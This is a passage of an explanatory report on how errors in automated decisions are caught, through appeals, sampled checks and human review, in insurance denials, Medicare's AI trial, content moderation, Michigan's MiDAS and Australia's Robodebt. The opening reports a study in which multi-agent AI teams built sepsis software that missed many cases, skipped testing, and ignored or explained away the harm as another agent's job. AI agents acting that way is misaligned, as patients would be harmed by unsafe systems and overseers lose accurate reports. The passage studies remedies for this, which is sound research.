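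The single agent did the whole job, while in the team a manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a separate agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not consistently have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on another task.

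Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists first studied in bystanders to emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, so they often didn't discover the harm. When they did, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. This is partly a side effect of good behaviour, because developers train agents not to exceed their instructions.

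In the sepsis task, three forms of ordinary review did not reliably close the gap: giving each agent its own reviewer, having agents review one another, and having the manager review everything. This was true even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system and for one agent to serve as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the code. Teams organised this way were about as safe as a single agent, including in their worst runs. The safety lead alone helped with most models, and the document alone helped only a little. The attorneys who reviewed drafts at the Veterans' Board had neither the safety lead's authority nor a suitable definition of an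 error.

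## Records of appeals and sampled checks in deployed automated systems

Experimenters can give reviewers cases with known answers, but an organisation that runs an automated system seldom knows which of its decisions were wrong. Usually, though, it can count how many decisions people appealed and how many of those appeals succeeded. US health insurers publish some of the most detailed such figures.

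### Health insurance denials

Many US insurers require *prior authorisation*, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers the private plans that serve more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled Americans. In 2024 these insurers ruled on 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 of the denials, and the insurers reversed four in five of those. Reviewers therefore saw about 0.9% of all decisions on appeal, and about 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

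Two other analyses, both by KFF, allow a comparison. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) covers three kinds of care after a hospital stay. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, refused to pay after treatment.

| Type of decision | Share denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
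|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorisation, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
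| HealthCare.gov, in-network bills, 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 34% |

In the three kinds of care after a hospital stay, people appealed more often when more money was at stake. A stay in a long-term care hospital costs traditional Medicare $43,000 on average, compared with $16,000 in a skilled nursing facility. Appeals were much rarer for HealthCare.gov bills, at about one for every 320 denials. The low rate is partly harmless, because a quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate or incomplete claim, and a clinic can often file a new claim instead of appealing. But many people also don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of insured adults believed they could take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

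None of these totals separates decisions made by AI from those made by older software or by staff. The closest available figures are for naviHealth, which Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* describes as a UnitedHealth-owned contractor that uses AI. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a study of 19 insurers by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that naviHealth handled half of the requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility and denied 14% of them. Insurers denied 11% of the requests they decided themselves, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

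Insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials across the whole group, so naviHealth was only slightly worse than the rest on this measure. Its best-known algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care, and the figures don't show what part it played in decisions about admission.

### A random sample of denials

HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reports on a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts read every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. The reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. More than 80% of appeals succeeded that year, but success rates on appeal do not measure error rates.

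The sample also makes it possible to estimate how many errors the appeals missed. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of denials, and insurers reversed a little over four-fifths of those, so appeals overturned about 6% of all denials. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, at least 7% of denials were wrong and were not overturned on appeal, so appeals caught less than half of the errors. Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* reports about 12,300 denials in that week, an estimated 1,631 of them wrong. Appeals would have left around 900 of those wrong denials in place.

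This is a rough estimate. A sample of 250 has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, and the appeal figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers for the whole year. Some decisions were probably reversed because a missing document arrived. Those first decisions were reasonable, so appeals probably caught even fewer real errors than estimated.

The sample also revealed causes of the wrongful denials. Some insurers were applying clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before approving a more advanced scan. Others said that files lacked documents when the records in them were sufficient. The inspector general recommended new guidance on insurers' own criteria, and the recommendation was marked as implemented in September 2023, more than four years after the sampled week.

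In a second sample, 18% of denied payments met the rules. Most of those errors occurred because staff overlooked something during manual processing or because software had not been programmed or updated correctly. A ban on AI would not have prevented these errors, since they came from people and older automation.

Both samples cover only denials, so they reveal no more about wrongful approvals than the appeals do.

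### Reversals made to avoid an outside reviewer

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. This does not happen automatically in Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, or in marketplace plans. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that among the largest insurers in 2025, 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplace. The inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers review their denials more carefully on the first appeal because an outside reviewer may see them next.

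A less flattering explanation is that an insurer may prefer to give in to anyone who appeals, because a defeat before the independent reviewer lowers its plan's public star rating. If few people appeal, the insurer can deny freely, reverse the denials that are appealed and still keep most of the savings. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A rate that high is unlikely if the insurer reviewed each file on its merits, unless nearly all of the appealed denials were plainly wrong.

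The threat of review by a higher tier works here much as it does in Cameron and Kornhauser's model, since most cases end before they reach that tier. The threat gives insurers a reason to answer appeals carefully, but it does little for patients who never file one. UnitedHealthcare has also sought to use machine learning to flag cases that were likely to be appealed. Such a forecast would let an insurer take less care over the rest.

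Appeal success rates also differ greatly between insurers. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports rates from 14% to 86% for inpatient rehabilitation and recommends that Medicare's administrators find out why. The new public figures for 2025 won't explain the difference, because insurers have to publish only percentages. A reader who sees that 0% of appeals succeeded can't tell whether every appeal failed or nobody appealed.

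### Medicare's AI-assisted trial

On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Private technology companies use AI to help decide whether traditional Medicare should pay for certain procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and face a medical review before payment. After a refusal, Medicare denies the associated claim, and the ordinary appeals process applies (Congressional Record, 2026).

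Besides allowing appeals, the rules require a human clinician to review every denial before the company issues it, and CMS audits the companies' decisions, as National Law Review describes. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites early figures from Texas, reported by the Washington Post, in which about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or 58%. In traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation programmes, appeals reversed less than 2% of denials (6.4% × 28.7%).

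If the Texas figures are typical, reviewing only appealed decisions would have left most of those refusals in place. But the figures cover a short period in one state, and nobody has reported whether the physicians were right.

The companies' pay, however, gives them an incentive to refuse requests, because they earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they do. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, they don't receive that payment if a resubmission or an appeal overturns the refusal. In Becker's terms, the company loses its gain and pays no further penalty, so k is zero and the deterrence threshold, g/(g + k), is 100%. If doctors successfully contest one wrongful refusal in ten, the company still keeps 90% of what it would have earned had nobody objected.

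A low quality score is meant to provide the missing penalty, but it cuts a company's payments by only 5–10%, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records. CMS can also expel a company that is often wrong, which would be a much stronger deterrent if companies believe it will happen.

People also can't appeal a decision they haven't received. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the first three months. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Another had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, and doctors complained that a third was sending blank or incomplete ones. The two companies whose replies are public blamed the rushed start and said they had largely fixed the problems.

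In Ohio, the error was in the opposite direction. The contractor told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Only CMS's own monitoring could show what those approvals cost.

EFF's records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them refused more than it approved. The records don't show how many people appealed. In June 2026, CMS was still being asked for that figure in a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026).

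The trial has changed how doctors behave. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a JAMA study by Neprash and Barnett. Over the first six months, steroid injections fell by about 15% in the six states relative to other states, and the other targeted procedures fell by about 20%. Procedures outside the trial did not change significantly. These figures include both requests that companies refused and requests that doctors stopped making, and they can't show how many of the missing procedures patients needed.

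Since June, the trial has exempted doctors with an approval rate of at least 80% for a year, according to *WISeR Model*, a page by the contractor Virtix Health. Dodge's factory plan also relaxes inspection after a good record, but still requires checks on a random fraction of the goods. Without a similar check, CMS would not learn whether exempt doctors follow the rules once nobody reads their requests.

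### Content moderation and account bans

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms two tiers of appeal. A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision, and it may not settle them by automated means alone. A user who loses can go to a certified outside body, whose ruling does not bind the platform. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Appeals can therefore expose posts wrongly left up as well as posts wrongly removed, whereas appeals in health insurance expose only wrongful denials.

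Very few disputes reach the second tier, review by outside bodies. By the European Commission's count, users have filed well over 100 million internal complaints, and roughly three in ten succeeded. In the first half of 2025 the outside bodies reviewed about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found against the platform in about half of those they closed. Some of these reversals don't reflect a mistake that anyone found, because one of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, rules for the user by default when a platform fails to hand over the disputed content. The totals also mix posts that software removed with posts that moderators removed.

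At Meta, as in Medicare Advantage, the prospect of outside review led to more reversals than the review itself. By the end of 2021, Meta's Oversight Board had received more than a million appeals and shortlisted 130. Once the Board asked about the shortlisted cases, Meta conceded that it had been wrong in 51. The Board overturned Meta in 14 of the 20 cases it decided in that period.

AI companies also ban accounts in large numbers, and Anthropic publishes figures on appeals. For the second half of 2025, it reported about 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals. Users appealed fewer than 4% of the bans and won about 3% of those appeals. The bans may be very accurate, and spammers have little reason to appeal when they can open another account. The reviewers may also be too ready to trust the first decision. Having someone outside the enforcement team review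 a random sample of unappealed bans would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to look for fraud. It applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. When an employer's records differed from a claimant's, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the answer was unsatisfactory or did not arrive within ten days, the program could find fraud without any human involvement. The state then demanded the benefits back, along with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

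Claimants had 30 days to appeal. But the program often posted its notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, sometimes years earlier. Many learned of the finding only after the deadline, when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

Lawyers who represented the unemployed saw the same pattern in one client after another. A federal lawsuit followed in 2015, the agency stopped issuing fully automated findings that year, and the state's auditor general criticised the system in 2016. The state eventually reviewed the cases and found that 85% of the about 40,000 findings made by the program alone were wrong, as were 44% of the about 22,600 others in which staff had played some part.

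With an error rate of 85%, almost any random check would have exposed the problem. The chance that five randomly chosen findings would all be correct is less than one in 10,000 (0.15⁵). Findings in which staff took part had a lower error rate, but it was still 44%, so human involvement does not guarantee accuracy.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also used simple automation. To find people who had received too much in benefits, the government took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job, their income for the year was A$26,000. The calculation therefore suggested that they had been earning A$1,000 a fortnight while they claimed unemployment benefits. Unless they could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before, they owed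 a debt.

Some people appealed, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard these cases, ruled that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. The government did not contest his rulings at the tribunal's next level, where a decision would have been public. First-level decisions were private and not binding in other cases, so the department could accept a loss and keep sending the same letters to everyone else.

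The second of two test cases in the Federal Court ended the scheme. In the first, the department recalculated the claimant's debt as zero before the court could rule. In the second, in November 2019, the government conceded that the debt had no lawful basis. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had known of the legal doubts from the start.

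Most of Michigan's claimants missed their chance to appeal. In Australia, appeals worked as they should under Shavell's first model, because people who knew they had been wronged appealed and reviewers agreed with them. The scheme continued for two more years because no rule required the department to apply a ruling to identical cases, or even to publish it. A requirement to rerun every decision that used the rejected method would have done more than any number of further individual appeals.

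### Utah's AI prescriptions

The newest example relies on sampling instead of appeals. In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

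The early stages are a reasonable test for common faults. A flaw that affected 3% of prescriptions would have a 95% chance of appearing among the first 100. If the physician found no errors in all 500, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 0.6%, assuming the physician recognises errors and later patients resemble the early ones.

What the weekly sample can detect depends on its size. Suppose it contains 20 prescriptions:

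| Share of prescriptions with the error | Chance of seeing one in a given week | Time for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 3 weeks |
| 1% | 18% | 15 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2% | About 3 years |

A sample of this size would reveal a serious decline within a month but would be nearly useless for catching a rare and dangerous mistake. That may be acceptable for acne creams from a fixed list, because the list limits the harm. The same schedule would be a poor choice for heart drugs. Utah would also be wise to restart the count whenever the company updates the model.

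File reviews also can't replace patient complaints. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, the prescription will look correct until the patient reacts to it.

### Rights to human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, is the best-known right of this kind. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where a contract or a person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Covering only decisions made by software alone leaves a large loophole, because an organisation can try to avoid the article by having an employee approve what the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders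 rely on it heavily.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it does not give them a general right to a new decision by a person. Its main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the systems most relevant here, such as those used in hiring and lending.

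California's privacy rules on automated decisions come closest to the proposal by Cohen and colleagues. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. People can opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. In many cases, a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to change the result.

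Several states instead require a person to be involved at the first stage of a health insurance denial. Since January 2025, California has allowed only licensed professionals to issue denials on medical grounds. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a blog post by a vendor, describes a Washington law that forbids insurers from denying prior authorisation based on AI alone, and lists similar statutes in Texas, Arizona and Maryland. Washington is also one of the six states in the federal WISeR trial. Its traditional Medicare patients depend on the trial's own rule about clinicians, which CMS could change without the state's consent.

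### Appeals written by AI

Shavell's analysis of costs suggests that caseloads should rise steeply once AI writes the appeals. The Medicare Advantage figures show no surge through 2024. The share of denials people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, then fell to 11.5% in 2024, the second full year in which ChatGPT was available. Writing the letter may not be the main obstacle for people who are ill or don't know they can appeal.

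AI tools have improved a great deal since 2024, so figures from that year are a weak guide to the present. The 2025 figures don't help, because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

A surge in appeals would quickly strain the system. If people had appealed half of the 4.1 million denials in 2024, insurers would have faced about two million appeals instead of 470,000. They could respond by hiring reviewers, using AI to answer appeals, or denying fewer requests. Denying fewer requests would be a gain if it spared patients wrongful denials, which insurers profit from mainly when nobody contests them. CMS is piloting the collection of more detailed data on requests, denials and appeals, and expects to require it from all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027, but KFF warns that researchers won't see the data for several years.
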